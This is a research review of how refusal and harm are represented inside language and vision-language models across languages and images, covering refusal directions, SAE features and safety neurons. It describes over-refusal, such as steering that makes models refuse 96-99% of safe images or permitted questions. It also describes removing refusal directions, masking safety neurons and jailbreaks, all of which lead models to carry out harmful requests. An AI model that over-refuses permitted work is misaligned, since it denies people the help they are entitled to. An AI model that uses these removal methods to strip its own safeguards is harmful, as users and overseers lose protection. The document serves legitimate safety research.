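In Llama and Qwen, the silhouette score for the separation between harmful and harmless prompts is higher in Yoruba than in German, although the models refuse reliably in German and rarely in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues say that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even when the two groups lie close together. That may be right, but it would make the score a poor guide to whether a model will refuse.

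The silhouette score can also understate how well one direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, because it uses the whole activation. Suppose the two groups differ by 2 units on average along one direction, while topic, length and wording vary along 100 others, and the standard deviation within each group is 1 along all 101. Two prompts from the same group are then about 14.21 apart and two from different groups about 14.35 apart, so the silhouette score is about 0.01. Yet along the one relevant direction, a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one 92% of the time.

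Aziz and colleagues measured this second quantity as AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They took a single direction from ten languages with plenty of training data and applied it to 23 languages in three models. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several where the model refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts. Their results indicate that the models usually detect harm in such languages, and that the failure to refuse arises at a later stage.

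They also found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages score lower along this direction, even when they still score higher than harmless ones. This can prevent refusal. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses when the score passes 6. In English, harmful prompts score about 10 and harmless ones about 2. In Swahili, they score about 5 and −1. The two groups are well separated in both languages, but no harmful Swahili prompt reaches 6. Adding 3 units along the direction moves the Swahili groups to about 8 and 2, so the model refuses only the harmful prompts. In Qwen2.5 7B, lower-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones to reach their highest refusal rate.

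This helps explain why the English direction still works in Bashkir and Tajik. The model's own harm signal may be too weak in these languages to cause a refusal, while the later layers respond to a stronger signal much as they do in English. The processing that follows recognition can be the same across languages even where the model recognises harm poorly. Adding the direction tests only that later processing, not how well the model recognises harm in Bashkir.

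Sharing at the later stage also has limits. Aziz and colleagues built a method that adds the direction only when a small classifier labels a prompt harmful, and removes it when the classifier labels the prompt harmless. With a classifier trained only on high-resource languages, refusal of harmful prompts in six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 54.5% on average, although in Llama it fell from 32.5% to 24.3%. Average refusal of harmless prompts stayed near 10%, partly because the classifier prevents the direction from being added for most of them. Adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language raised refusal of harmful prompts to 67.2% on average over all three models, with 12.7% of harmless prompts refused.

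The classifier had missed 93.7% of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered. For Qwen, it had caught 67.8% of them, but the model answered even though the method added the direction. Better detection would fix most of Gemma's failures but fewer than a third of Qwen's.

### Refusal is a response to perceived harm

Zhao and colleagues argue that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. If so, removing a refusal direction need not change whether the model represents a request as harmful. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions they found was only about 0.1.

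Only their tests on harmful requests bear on removal. When they asked the model whether such a request could cause harm, pushing the activation against the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but pushing it against the refusal direction did not. They also fine-tuned a model on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model began to answer new harmful requests, but its internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, similarly weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

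Wang and colleagues use a refusal direction, although they compute it from harmful and harmless prompts. From the harmful training prompts, they kept only those the model was inclined to refuse, and they chose the candidate direction with the greatest effect on refusal. They describe their analysis as "downstream" of the point where the model identifies harm. Aziz and colleagues compute a direction in much the same way but call it a harmfulness direction. Their AUC results show that it tracks harm even where refusal fails, but to meet Zhao and colleagues' standard, they would also have to show that it changes the model's judgement.

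When removing the English direction makes a model comply in Korean, the result is therefore evidence that the two languages share a mechanism for refusal, but not that they share a representation of harm. Zhao and colleagues asked the models their question about harm only in English.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) gives some evidence that perception of harm is shared across languages. It computed a harm direction for each of six languages in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and Indian languages. The English direction had a cosine of about 0.90 with the Indian ones, but it was longer, at 37.4 against 22 to 25. This difference in length fits the weaker scores that Aziz and colleagues found in other models. In every language, the harm direction was nearly at right angles to the direction separating refused from answered requests.

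Adding the harm direction throughout the answer made Sarvam refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in Indian languages. It made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests, and adding a random direction of equal length caused refusals in about 13% of cases. The earlier addition experiments lacked these two controls. The sample is small, and the interval for the 65% figure runs from 50% to 78%. The experiment tests whether the harm direction causes refusal in these languages. The evidence that English shares this direction comes from the cosine similarity.

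The later stage looks less shared in Sarvam than in Qwen. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harm at each depth. English and each Indian language shared five to seven of these experts in the middle of the network, but at most two at the end. This could explain why the model detects harm in Hindi but still fails to refuse. The evidence is only correlational, though, and different experts could write the same signal into the residual stream. Sarvam also writes its reasoning mostly in Latin script when it answers in Indian languages, so part of what looks language-neutral may be English.

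### How far "universal" holds

The title of Wang and colleagues' paper limits universality to safety-aligned languages, but the line between safety-aligned and partially aligned languages isn't sharp. Ivanova classes Belarusian as only partially aligned because Qwen2.5 14B answered 24.7% of the harmful requests in it. Wang and colleagues count Korean and Thai as safety-aligned, though Qwen2.5 7B answered 23.4% of harmful requests in Korean and 21.0% in Thai. Belarusian behaves like those two languages, both when the refusal direction is taken from it and when a direction from another language is tested in it. It is also in the same class as Thai on a common 0-to-5 scale of language resources. The Belarusian result therefore adds another example of the original finding more than it extends the finding to a new kind of language.

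It matters more whether a language is the source of the refusal direction or the one it is tested on. Removing the English direction reduced refusals in every language tested, including Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. But a language seems to need reliable refusals of its own to be a good source. The directions taken from Yoruba and Bashkir were weak, and the one from Tajik worked in some languages. On this evidence, refusal directions are not universal in the strong sense that one taken from any language works in all the others.

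Arabic may be an exception even when the direction comes from English. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) used an English direction to strengthen refusal in four models. The clearest gains were in Igala, a language of Nigeria, where refusals of harmful requests rose by 75 percentage points in Mistral 7B and 49 points in Qwen2.5 7B. Both models refused 6% of harmless requests. In Arabic, the same method mostly reduced refusals, which Faruna attributes to a mismatch between the geometry of Arabic and English.

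The Arabic result needs to be replicated before it can be relied on. Faruna reports that Qwen2.5 7B refused only 11% of harmful Arabic requests before steering, while Wang and colleagues found that the same model refused about 84%. A reported 21-point gain for Arabic on Llama 3 8B would raise the refusal rate from 90% to more than 100%. The positive results also have problems. Steering made Llama 3 8B refuse 96% to 100% of harmless requests. A single annotator read a sample of the answers and found that most of the supposed refusals from the smaller models were statements of uncertainty about the language.

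All the PolyRefuse results come from requests translated from English. They show that an English refusal direction works on these translations, but nobody has yet run the same removal and addition tests on harmful requests that speakers of Yoruba, Bashkir or Tajik wrote themselves.

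## SAE features and neurons for harm tested across languages

English refusal directions change refusal in nearly every language tested. But such a direction combines everything that separates two sets of prompts, so its success doesn't show that a single SAE feature for harm would also work across languages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for such features in three chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and eight languages (English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi), and intervened on some of them. However, they chose the features separately in each language and didn't test whether a feature chosen in English works in another language.

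### Features that predict a harmful answer

Upadhyaya and Sikdar translated 7,745 English questions about risky uses of technology into seven other languages with Google Translate. Each model answered the questions, and three other language models judged whether each answer was harmful. On a sample, their majority vote matched human labels about 94% of the time.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar then recorded the features' strengths on each question and calculated how well each feature predicted the label of the answer. Their measure was mutual information:

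MI = sum over s and y of p(s, y) log [p(s, y) / (p(s) p(y))]

Here s is the feature's strength and y is the label, harmful or harmless. If half the answers are harmful, a feature that is active before every harmful answer and no others has an MI of 1 bit, and a feature that is active equally often before both kinds has an MI of 0. For each layer and language, the "harm features" are the five with the highest MI among those that are stronger before harmful answers, and the "harmless features" are the five with the highest MI among those that are stronger before harmless answers. Applying the same method to the language of the question gives five "language features" for each language.

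A harm feature in this sense separates the questions that the model goes on to answer harmfully from those it refuses or answers safely. Almost every question in the collection touches on something harmful, so the feature doesn't detect harmful content. It could respond to a subject that the model's safety training covered badly, or to a way of phrasing questions that tends to get past that training.

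### Two measures of overlap

To compare two lists of features, Upadhyaya and Sikdar first count the features that appear on both. The Jaccard overlap is

J(A, B) = number of features on both lists / number of features on either list

Two lists of five that share one feature score 1/9, or 0.11, and two that share three score 3/7, or 0.43.

The second measure, "decoder cosine", compares the directions that the features add to the residual stream. For each feature in A, it takes the highest cosine similarity with any feature in B, then averages the results. If the highest similarities for five features are 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 2.0 / 5 = 0.4. The score can be high when the Jaccard overlap is low, because two different features may add similar directions. A feature on both lists has a similarity of 1 with itself, so two lists of five that share three features score at least 0.6.

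Upadhyaya and Sikdar use these measures to compare harm features with language features within one language, and harm features between two languages. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the harm features for Hindi and the features that mark text as Hindi have an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.09 but a decoder cosine of 0.57. In Gemma, the corresponding cosines are 0.08 to 0.13 across the eight languages. They judge whether a score is high by comparing it with the same model's other layers, not with randomly chosen features. Two sets of five random directions would score about 0.02 in a space of Llama's size, but SAE features are not random directions, so the proper baseline may be higher.

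### Results of the interventions

The table shows the results of all eight interventions on held-out questions from the original collection. Upadhyaya and Sikdar identified the language of each line of the answer, and the last column shows the change in the share of lines in the expected language.

| Language | Model | Intervention | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Change in share of expected language |
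|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Llama | Ablate harm features | 27.16% | 8.21% | Large fall |
| Hindi | Qwen | Ablate harm features | 50.93% | 19.64% | Large fall |
| Hindi | Gemma | Ablate harm features | 10.86% | 7.54% | Little change |
| German | Llama | Raise harmless features | 28.29% | 16.15% | −0.057 |
| Arabic | Gemma | Raise harm features | 4.71% | 8.79% | −0.034 |
| Vietnamese | Llama | Swap in Chinese harm features | 26.45% | 20.14% | −0.004 |
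| Vietnamese | Qwen | Swap in Chinese harm features | 19.64% | 15.64% | −0.613 |
| Vietnamese | Gemma | Swap in Chinese harm features | 9.71% | 7.86% | −0.051 |

The two largest effects were on Hindi, where harmful answers fell by 19 points in Llama and 31 points in Qwen. These effects are also the hardest to interpret, because both models wrote much less Hindi, and only 76% of Llama's answers and 79% of Qwen's were highly fluent. The judging models were instructed to count incoherent answers as safe, so some of the drop may come from broken text. In Gemma, the output stayed in Hindi and 95% of answers were highly fluent, but harmful answers fell by only 3.3 points.

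The German result is easier to interpret. Raising the harmless features in Llama lowered harmful answers by 12.14 points, while 92% of the answers remained highly fluent and nearly all the output stayed in German. Features that predict harmless answers in German can therefore help cause them. The test used only risky questions, so it doesn't show whether the model would also refuse ordinary requests more often.

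Raising the harm features in Gemma increased the share of harmful answers in Arabic by 4.08 points. The effect is small, but damage to the model's Arabic is unlikely to explain it. The judges counted incoherent text as safe, so such damage should have lowered the share.

None of these experiments has a random-feature control. The method also discards the SAE's reconstruction error, and the paper doesn't report a run with the unedited reconstruction, so discarding the error could cause some of the change in harmful answers.

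Upadhyaya and Sikdar also ablated Llama's harm features on a second set of prompts, MultiJail, without choosing new ones. Harmful answers fell by about seven points in all four languages tested:

| Language | Before | After | Share of harmful answers removed | Change of language | Highly fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.22% | 5.12% | 58% | 0.039 | 92.6% |
| Arabic | 20.87% | 13.64% | 35% | 0.105 | 88.2% |
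| Vietnamese | 26.45% | 19.55% | 26% | 0.195 | 80.0% |
| Chinese | 28.52% | 21.72% | 24% | 0.225 | 80.4% |

The percentage-point changes are similar, but the ablation removed more than half of the harmful answers in English and only about a quarter in Chinese. Since each language again had its own features, the experiment tests whether features transfer between collections of prompts rather than between languages. The starting rate for Vietnamese, 26.45%, is identical to the rate in the first collection, which may be a copying error.

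### When the model changes language

Other researchers have found parts of models that affect the output language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same sentences in ten languages to find SAE features that respond mainly to one language. *Steering into New Embedding Spaces* (2025) found that, for almost every language tried, intervening on neurons associated with that language made the model more likely to write in it. Changing more neurons made the text less natural.

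An intervention on a harm feature can have the same effect by accident. Ablating a feature of strength f and direction d changes the activation's component along a language direction l by

change along l = −f (d · l)

At the layers where Upadhyaya and Sikdar intervened, Hindi harm features had an average cosine with the language direction of 0.54 in Qwen and 0.04 in Gemma. At those averages, ablating a feature of strength 10 would remove 5.4 units along the language direction in Qwen and 0.4 in Gemma. Qwen was the model that lost much of its ability to use Hindi.

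The paper concludes that decoder cosine predicts how much an intervention will damage language and fluency. The results broadly support this, but a higher cosine doesn't always mean more damage. Qwen's Hindi features had a higher cosine than Llama's (0.541 against 0.518), yet Qwen's answers were slightly more fluent. On MultiJail, the cosine was higher for Vietnamese than for Chinese, but more of the Chinese output changed language. For the Vietnamese–Chinese swap, the paper also uses a different predictor, the similarity between the two languages' safety features.

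In that swap, Upadhyaya and Sikdar ablated the Vietnamese harmless features and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones, at the same arbitrarily chosen layer in each model. If the labels were right, this should have made harmful answers more common, because it removed the features that predict safe answers and kept harm features active. Harmful answers instead became less common in all three models. Upadhyaya and Sikdar present this as a modest safety improvement, but the decrease is evidence that the labels are wrong, or at least that the features don't cause in Vietnamese the behaviour they predict there.

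Qwen's output shows one way the number could fall. In an example from the paper, a user asks in Vietnamese how to disguise the contents of a package. Qwen gives advice in Vietnamese before the swap and refuses in Chinese after it. Across all answers, the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 0.613, and only 64% of answers were highly fluent. Upadhyaya and Sikdar call this a complete shift of language, but unless the share started well below 1, a good part of the output was still Vietnamese.

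The change of language alone could account for a fall of this size. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 20% of the time when it writes Vietnamese and 13.5% of the time when it writes Chinese. An intervention that only moves 61% of the answers into Chinese gives

0.39 × 20% + 0.61 × 13.5% ≈ 16%

That is a fall of four points, the same as in Qwen. The user also doesn't get a safer assistant in Vietnamese, because many of the answers are now in a language they may not read.

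A feature that controls output language could have been selected as a harm feature. If Qwen tends to answer risky Vietnamese questions in Vietnamese but refuse them in Chinese, any feature that makes it write Vietnamese will predict harmful answers. Ablating that feature would then both change the output language and lower the share of harmful answers. Comparing the language of refusals and answers before the intervention would show whether Qwen has this tendency.

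As a control, described in an appendix, Upadhyaya and Sikdar repeated the swap in Qwen with safety features whose directions were almost at right angles to the language features. The share of Vietnamese changed by only about 0.01, and harmful answers fell from 19.64% to 17.21%. This run also discarded the reconstruction error, so discarding it can't by itself explain why the first swap changed the language. It could still explain the 2.43-point fall in harmful answers, though that fall isn't clearly different from zero. If the run covered all 1,500 held-out questions, and the answers before and after are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 5.2 points to a rise of 0.3.

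### Toxicity neurons chosen in English

An older neuron study, *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024), comes closer to the missing test. It used only English text to choose neurons linked to toxic language, then intervened on them in 17 languages. The model, mGPT, is a small multilingual model that continues text and was not trained to refuse requests.

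A neuron of this kind resembles an SAE feature, except that it is part of the model itself. It computes a number a from the residual stream x and adds that multiple of a fixed vector v:

a = σ(k · x), output = a v

The vector k determines what activates the neuron, v determines what it writes, and σ is a fixed function that keeps the activation a close to zero or slightly negative when the input matches k poorly. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on toxic and harmless English comments, which gave them a direction for toxicity. They took the 100 neurons whose v was closest to that direction and kept the 36 that were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts.

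Lowering the activity of those 36 neurons, out of 196,608, reduced the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activity of four neurons linked to sexual content made the model turn neutral openings such as "I want to" into obscene sentences in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. The paper gives only one example per language for this second test, and neither test has a random-neuron control. The paper reports fluency only for a separate training experiment, so the fall in toxicity could be partly due to damage to the text.

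The neurons' output vectors suggest why the effect crosses languages. Li and colleagues checked which words each vector v favours and found words for the same subject in many languages. One neuron favours words for sex in English, Russian, French and Italian, among others. These neurons seem to supply toxic vocabulary directly, whereas a refusal feature has to affect how the model decides to respond. Their transfer is good evidence that a component found in English can have the same kind of effect in other languages, but weaker evidence about refusal.

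In the training experiment, the chance that mGPT would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9% on average after training on English examples alone. The reduction was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. It tended to be larger in languages where mGPT represents a sentence much like its English translation (correlation 0.73), which suggests that transfer may be weaker where the representations differ more. Two years later, *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) still described the evaluation of such interventions across languages as "nascent".

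### Safety neurons shared with English

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, studied refusal directly. They use "neuron" to mean a single row or column of a weight matrix in a model's attention layers. To find a language's safety neurons, they switched off each neuron, measured how much the model's output changed, and kept the neurons that had a large effect on harmful requests but not on ordinary ones. A language's shared safety neurons are those that are also safety neurons for English.

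Zhang and colleagues then masked groups of neurons and counted how often the model carried out harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the increase in this rate in percentage points. The first column is the average over all tested languages, and the second excludes English.

| Model and prompts | All safety neurons masked | Only shared ones masked | Random neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|
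| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | +25.85 | +9.46 | −0.22 and +0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | +36.76 | +6.35 | +1.32 and +0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | +32.56 | +11.85 | +2.68 and +0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | +36.01 | +5.66 | +2.81 and +1.38 |

Masking the shared neurons weakened refusal more than masking random ones did, so some neurons that matter for refusal in English also matter in other languages. An answer counted as a success only if it carried out the harmful request, so broken text is unlikely to explain the increase in successes. The random neurons are a weak control, though, because Zhang and colleagues didn't match them to the shared neurons for importance on ordinary requests.

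Masking the safety neurons a language shares with English has between about a sixth and just over a third of the effect of masking all the safety neurons. This doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claims that the two cause a "comparable" collapse and that other languages rely strictly on the neurons they share with English. Refusal in these languages seems to depend a good deal on neurons that aren't on the English list, though the remaining effect doesn't measure their contribution exactly, because groups of neurons can compensate for each other. Zhang and colleagues also used data from each language to decide which English neurons were shared, so this is not a test of neurons chosen in English alone.

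In a second experiment, they trained only the English safety neurons, using refusals translated into several languages. On AdvBench-x, the rate at which Llama carried out harmful requests fell from 30.2% to 0.2%. Training the same number of random neurons on the same data lowered it to 5.2%, so most of the drop in Llama came from the multilingual data. The choice of neurons mattered more in Qwen3, where the rate fell from 15.6% to 1.1% with the English safety neurons and to 9.6% with random ones.

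The benefit reached Bengali even when Zhang and colleagues left it out of the training data. Llama's rate in Bengali fell from 72.9% to 15.2% on one set of prompts and from 65.7% to 12.8% on the other. (The paper's tables are inconsistent about which set is which.) The effects of safety training can therefore spread between languages, but the original neurons may not have worked in Bengali beforehand, since training can change how a neuron behaves.

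### Why English features look isolated

Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that English safety features overlap least with those of other languages. The table shows the highest scores between English and any other language in the last third of each model.

| Model | Jaccard overlap, at most | Decoder cosine, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.033 | 0.091 |
| Qwen | 0.125 | 0.248 |
| Gemma | 0.042 | 0.101 |

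In Qwen, by contrast, the harm features for Arabic and Russian have an overlap of 0.515 and a cosine similarity of 0.684. A single English refusal direction works across many languages, which is puzzling if English harm features have so little in common with those in other languages.

The paper's statements about harmless features conflict. According to the results section, harmless features are more universal across languages than harm features late in Llama, and they also have the highest scores in Qwen. According to the discussion, harmless features in both models are more tied to particular languages, so refusal should be harder to transfer than the detection of harm. The two statements may refer to different comparisons, since a feature can be common to several languages and still resemble the language features of each. But the within-language results fit the first statement better.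 Harm features become more tied to language in the later layers of both models, while harmless features show a weaker rise in Qwen and don't rise above their early level in Llama. In Gemma, however, late harm features are more widely shared across languages than harmless ones.

Part of the puzzle may come from comparing different things. The refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, while these SAE features separate risky questions that get harmful answers from risky questions that don't. The overlap scores also measure only which features predict an answer in each language, whereas the refusal-direction experiments tested the effect of an intervention.

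A list of five features may also be too short to reveal a mechanism that uses many. Suppose refusal draws equally on the same 20 features in English and German, and the features' directions are orthogonal. The English and German refusal directions would then be identical. But if chance decided which five features ranked highest in each language, the two lists would share only 1.25 features on average, for a Jaccard overlap of about 0.15.

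Real refusal directions seem to combine several features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke one down into seven SAE features for hedging, politeness, apology and similar wording. Only one of them produced the opening word that carried the causal effect, so a list of the best predictors can consist mostly of features that accompany refusal without causing it. Different features in earlier layers could also lead to the same direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lee and colleagues that traced earlier features that activate the refusal direction. None of this work compares languages. A short list would lower the overlap for every pair of languages, so it doesn't explain why English comes last.

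The SAE dictionary is one possible explanation. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained the SAEs for Llama and Qwen on general text and chat logs, mostly in English. An SAE trained on plenty of English can learn separate features for narrow kinds of English text, while the other languages may share a few broad features.

Studies of language features give this explanation only mixed support. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used an SAE trained on data that was 74% English, and found fewer language-specific features for English and the other major languages in that data than for the rest. *LangFIR* (2026) also found the fewest for English, and suggests that general concepts are entangled with the model's representation of English. If so, other languages should share many English harm features. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications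 and Transferability* (2025) is consistent with this, because classifiers trained on SAE features from English text also detected toxic text in other languages, with moderate losses, though it tested only detection.

Translation could also separate English from the other languages. The questions were originally written in English, and one system translated them into the other seven languages. Features that respond to stiff or unusual wording could therefore be common to those seven and absent in English. Features that affect whether the model answers in the user's language or switches to another could follow the same pattern, if the switch often comes with a refusal.

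A direct test would apply the five English harm features and the English refusal direction to the same Hindi questions, at the same layer and with changes of equal size. If the direction works and the features don't, ranking more features would show whether the list was too short. Repeating the comparison with an SAE trained on equal amounts of text in each language and with questions written by Hindi speakers would test the other two explanations.

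## Text-derived harm and refusal directions tested on images

Tests on images, like most tests across languages, have used refusal directions more than single SAE features. Researchers compute a direction from written prompts, then change the model's activations along it while a vision-language model processes a picture. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) ran the fullest test so far in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. They found that a direction taken from text affects refusal on images, but can also make a model refuse to describe almost any picture, including harmless ones.

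### Strengthening a text direction while models describe pictures

D'Incà and colleagues started with 100 harmful and 100 harmless written instructions. They kept the harmful ones that the model refused and the harmless ones it answered, and took the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the input. This gave one direction for each layer, without using any images. They asked Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B to describe pictures from ViSU, a collection of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images.

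Their intervention strengthens whatever component the activation x already has along the refusal direction r, which has length one:

x′ = x + α (x · r) r

With α = 1, the intervention doubles an activation's component along the refusal direction, so 4 becomes 8 and −4 becomes −8. This moves the activation further towards refusal if the component is positive and further away if it is negative. If harmful pictures had positive components and harmless ones had negative components, the intervention would make the model refuse the harmful pictures and still describe the harmless ones.

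Without steering, Gemma 3 refused to describe 18.2% of the unsafe images, Qwen3-VL 14.2% and InternVL 11.2%, and none of them refused more than 0.5% of the safe ones. With steering at α = 1, applied to one layer at a time, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones at the vast majority of layers. The text direction therefore had some of the intended effect on images. But steering also made the models refuse many safe images, including 96.4% of them when it was applied at layer 10 of Gemma 3.

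Raising the intervention strength α didn't solve the problem. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL, it increased refusals of both safe and unsafe images. Gemma refused fewer safe images than the other two, but its safety on unsafe images had already worsened at α = 2. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with pictures, also fell at higher α.

### Why safe pictures moved towards refusal

To find the cause, D'Incà and colleagues compared Gemma's activations for 100 safe and 100 unsafe images with its average activations for text. Both kinds of image had a large positive component along the refusal direction. They concluded that image input shifts activations in that direction, whatever the image shows.

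A two-number example shows how this makes the intervention go wrong. Suppose the refusal direction is r = (1, 0) and the model refuses when the first number exceeds 8.

1. Any picture contributes (6, 3) to the activation.
2. Harmless content adds (−1, 2) and harmful content adds (1, 2), so the activations are (5, 5) for a safe picture and (7, 5) for an unsafe one.
3. The model describes both, because 5 and 7 are below 8.
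4. Steering with α = 1 doubles the first number, to 10 and 14, and the model now refuses both.

The safe picture's content points away from refusal, but the effect of being a picture is six times as large and points towards it. The intervention amplifies the sum of the two, which points towards refusal.

D'Incà and colleagues measure the problem with a separation score:

Sep = average cosine of unsafe images with r − average cosine of safe images with r

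In the example, the cosines are 0.81 and 0.71, and the score computed from the unrounded values is 0.11. A score near zero means the two kinds of image align with r almost equally. The scores were low in all three real models and closest to zero in Gemma, where the safe images were positively aligned with the refusal direction.

### Subtracting the average of coloured images

The correction needs an estimate of what being a picture contributes. Averaging ordinary photographs could also remove some of the signal for harm, so D'Incà and colleagues used randomly coloured images, which show nothing in particular. They ran these through the model, averaged the activations to get m, and measured each new activation from that average:

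corrected activation = x − m

If m is (6, 3) in the toy example, the corrected activations are (−1, 2) for the safe picture and (1, 2) for the unsafe one. Their cosines with r are −0.45 and 0.45, and the separation score rises from 0.11 to 0.89. The score also rose across layers in the real models. Few images are needed. Averaging over 8 coloured images instead of 128 changed Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for unsafe images only from 78.5% to 77.8%.

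The higher score doesn't mean that the correction adds information about harm. For an unsafe image u and a safe image s,

(u − m) · r − (s − m) · r = u · r − s · r

In the toy example, the gap along the refusal direction is 2 both before and after the subtraction. The AUC that Aziz and colleagues used across languages would not change either, because it depends only on how the inputs rank along a direction. The cosines change because the subtraction moves the zero point and removes a large component that the vectors share. Moving the zero point matters for the intervention, which depends on which side of zero an activation lies. Aziz and colleagues found a shift the opposite way for low-resource languages.

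The shared component in this experiment may not come only from the picture. The direction came from many kinds of written instructions, whereas every image came with a request to describe it, and that request may also move the activation. Replacing the picture with a written description while keeping the request would help separate the two effects.

### Refusals before and after the correction

The full method, which D'Incà and colleagues call MARS, intervenes only when the corrected activation has a positive component along r. It then adds a push along r to the original activation. The length of the push is the distance from the corrected activation to the nearer of two average text activations, one for refused instructions and one for answered ones. An image with a barely positive component can therefore get as large a push as one with a much larger component. MARS acts at a single layer,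 chosen without using any safe or unsafe images.

The table gives the percentage of ViSU images that each model refused to describe. It includes two further models, Molmo2 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. The middle columns show MARS without the subtraction.

| Model | Unmodified: safe | Unmodified: unsafe | No subtraction: safe | No subtraction: unsafe | Full method: safe | Full method: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
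| Gemma 3 | 0.1 | 18.2 | 4.0 | 26.4 | 1.3 | 43.3 |
| Molmo2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 7.3 | 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5 | 11.2 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 10.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 97.9 | 2.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 5.3 | 66.4 | 0.6 | 51.1 |

The Molmo2 results show why the test needs safe images as a control. Without the subtraction, the text direction raised the model's refusals of unsafe images from 0.2% to 97.1%, but the model also refused 99.2% of safe images, so the direction had made it refuse images in general. With the subtraction, it refused 68.1% of unsafe images and 7.3% of safe ones. The effect on unsafe images is smaller, but the difference between the two rates is much better evidence that the text direction responds to harm in images.

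The subtraction is less clearly an improvement in the two Qwen models. It reduced the gap between refusal rates on unsafe and safe inputs from 83.1 to 76.3 points in Qwen3-VL, and from 61.1 to 50.5 in Qwen3.5. In both models, it prevented some false refusals but lost more correct ones. How much the image format distorts the result therefore has to be measured in each model.

A control set should include harmless questions about pictures as well as requests to describe safe ones, because descriptions alone don't reveal every side effect. The full method made Qwen3.5 refuse only 0.6% of the safe ViSU images, but its accuracy fell from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro and from 50.8% to 38.2% on the related MMMU test. This loss of 11 to 13 points is large, though D'Incà and colleagues describe it as modest over-refusal. The other four models kept their accuracy.

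Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, found the same problem on a task unrelated to harm. They steered a model to decline questions outside certain school subjects, using a refusal vector computed from images and text together. Without a mechanism to protect permitted questions, the model declined 95% of questions outside those subjects and 97% of those inside them. With the mechanism, the rates were 95% and 0.5%. Testing only the questions the model should decline would not have revealed this difference.

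The corrected results support two separate claims about images. The text direction distinguishes unsafe pictures from safe ones well enough to decide when to intervene, and pushing along it makes the models refuse. Because MARS intervenes only on images that its test flags, the low refusal rate on safe images mostly reflects the first claim. Pushing along r might still make a model refuse a safe picture if the test flagged it.

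The study strengthened the refusal direction but didn't remove it, so it doesn't show that the models' own refusals of unsafe images depend on that direction. It also didn't test a random direction of the same length, which would be a useful control because the added vector can be as long as the distance between an image's activation and the average activations for text.

### Harmful requests with pictures, and video

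When a request only asks a model to describe a photograph, any harm is in the image rather than the text. D'Incà and colleagues also used HADES, which pairs harmful instructions with harmful images that contain written cues. When they reworded the instructions neutrally, leaving the harm only in the image, refusal rates fell by 31 to 72 percentage points across the five models.

MARS restored many of these refusals. It also increased refusals on Video-SafetyBench, which pairs unsafe videos with requests that sound harmless, although D'Incà and colleagues used no video to build MARS. The table gives refusal rates in percent, and the HADES columns are for the neutral wording.

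| Model | HADES: unmodified | HADES: steered | Video: unmodified | Video: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 17.9 | 59.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Molmo2 | 17.2 | 95.8 | 28.8 | 69.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 16.7 | 88.3 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 62.0 | 98.3 | 28.8 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 65.3 | 99.5 | 26.2 | 78.2 |

(For Molmo2, the paper also gives steered rates of 92.0% on HADES and 67.8% on video.)

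These increases are weaker evidence than the ViSU results because neither collection included safe counterparts. In Molmo2, image input alone was enough to cause refusals before the correction. Video input could have a similar effect that the correction, which uses an average over still, coloured images, doesn't fully remove. Testing harmless videos with the same kinds of request would show how much of the increase from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL is specific to harm.

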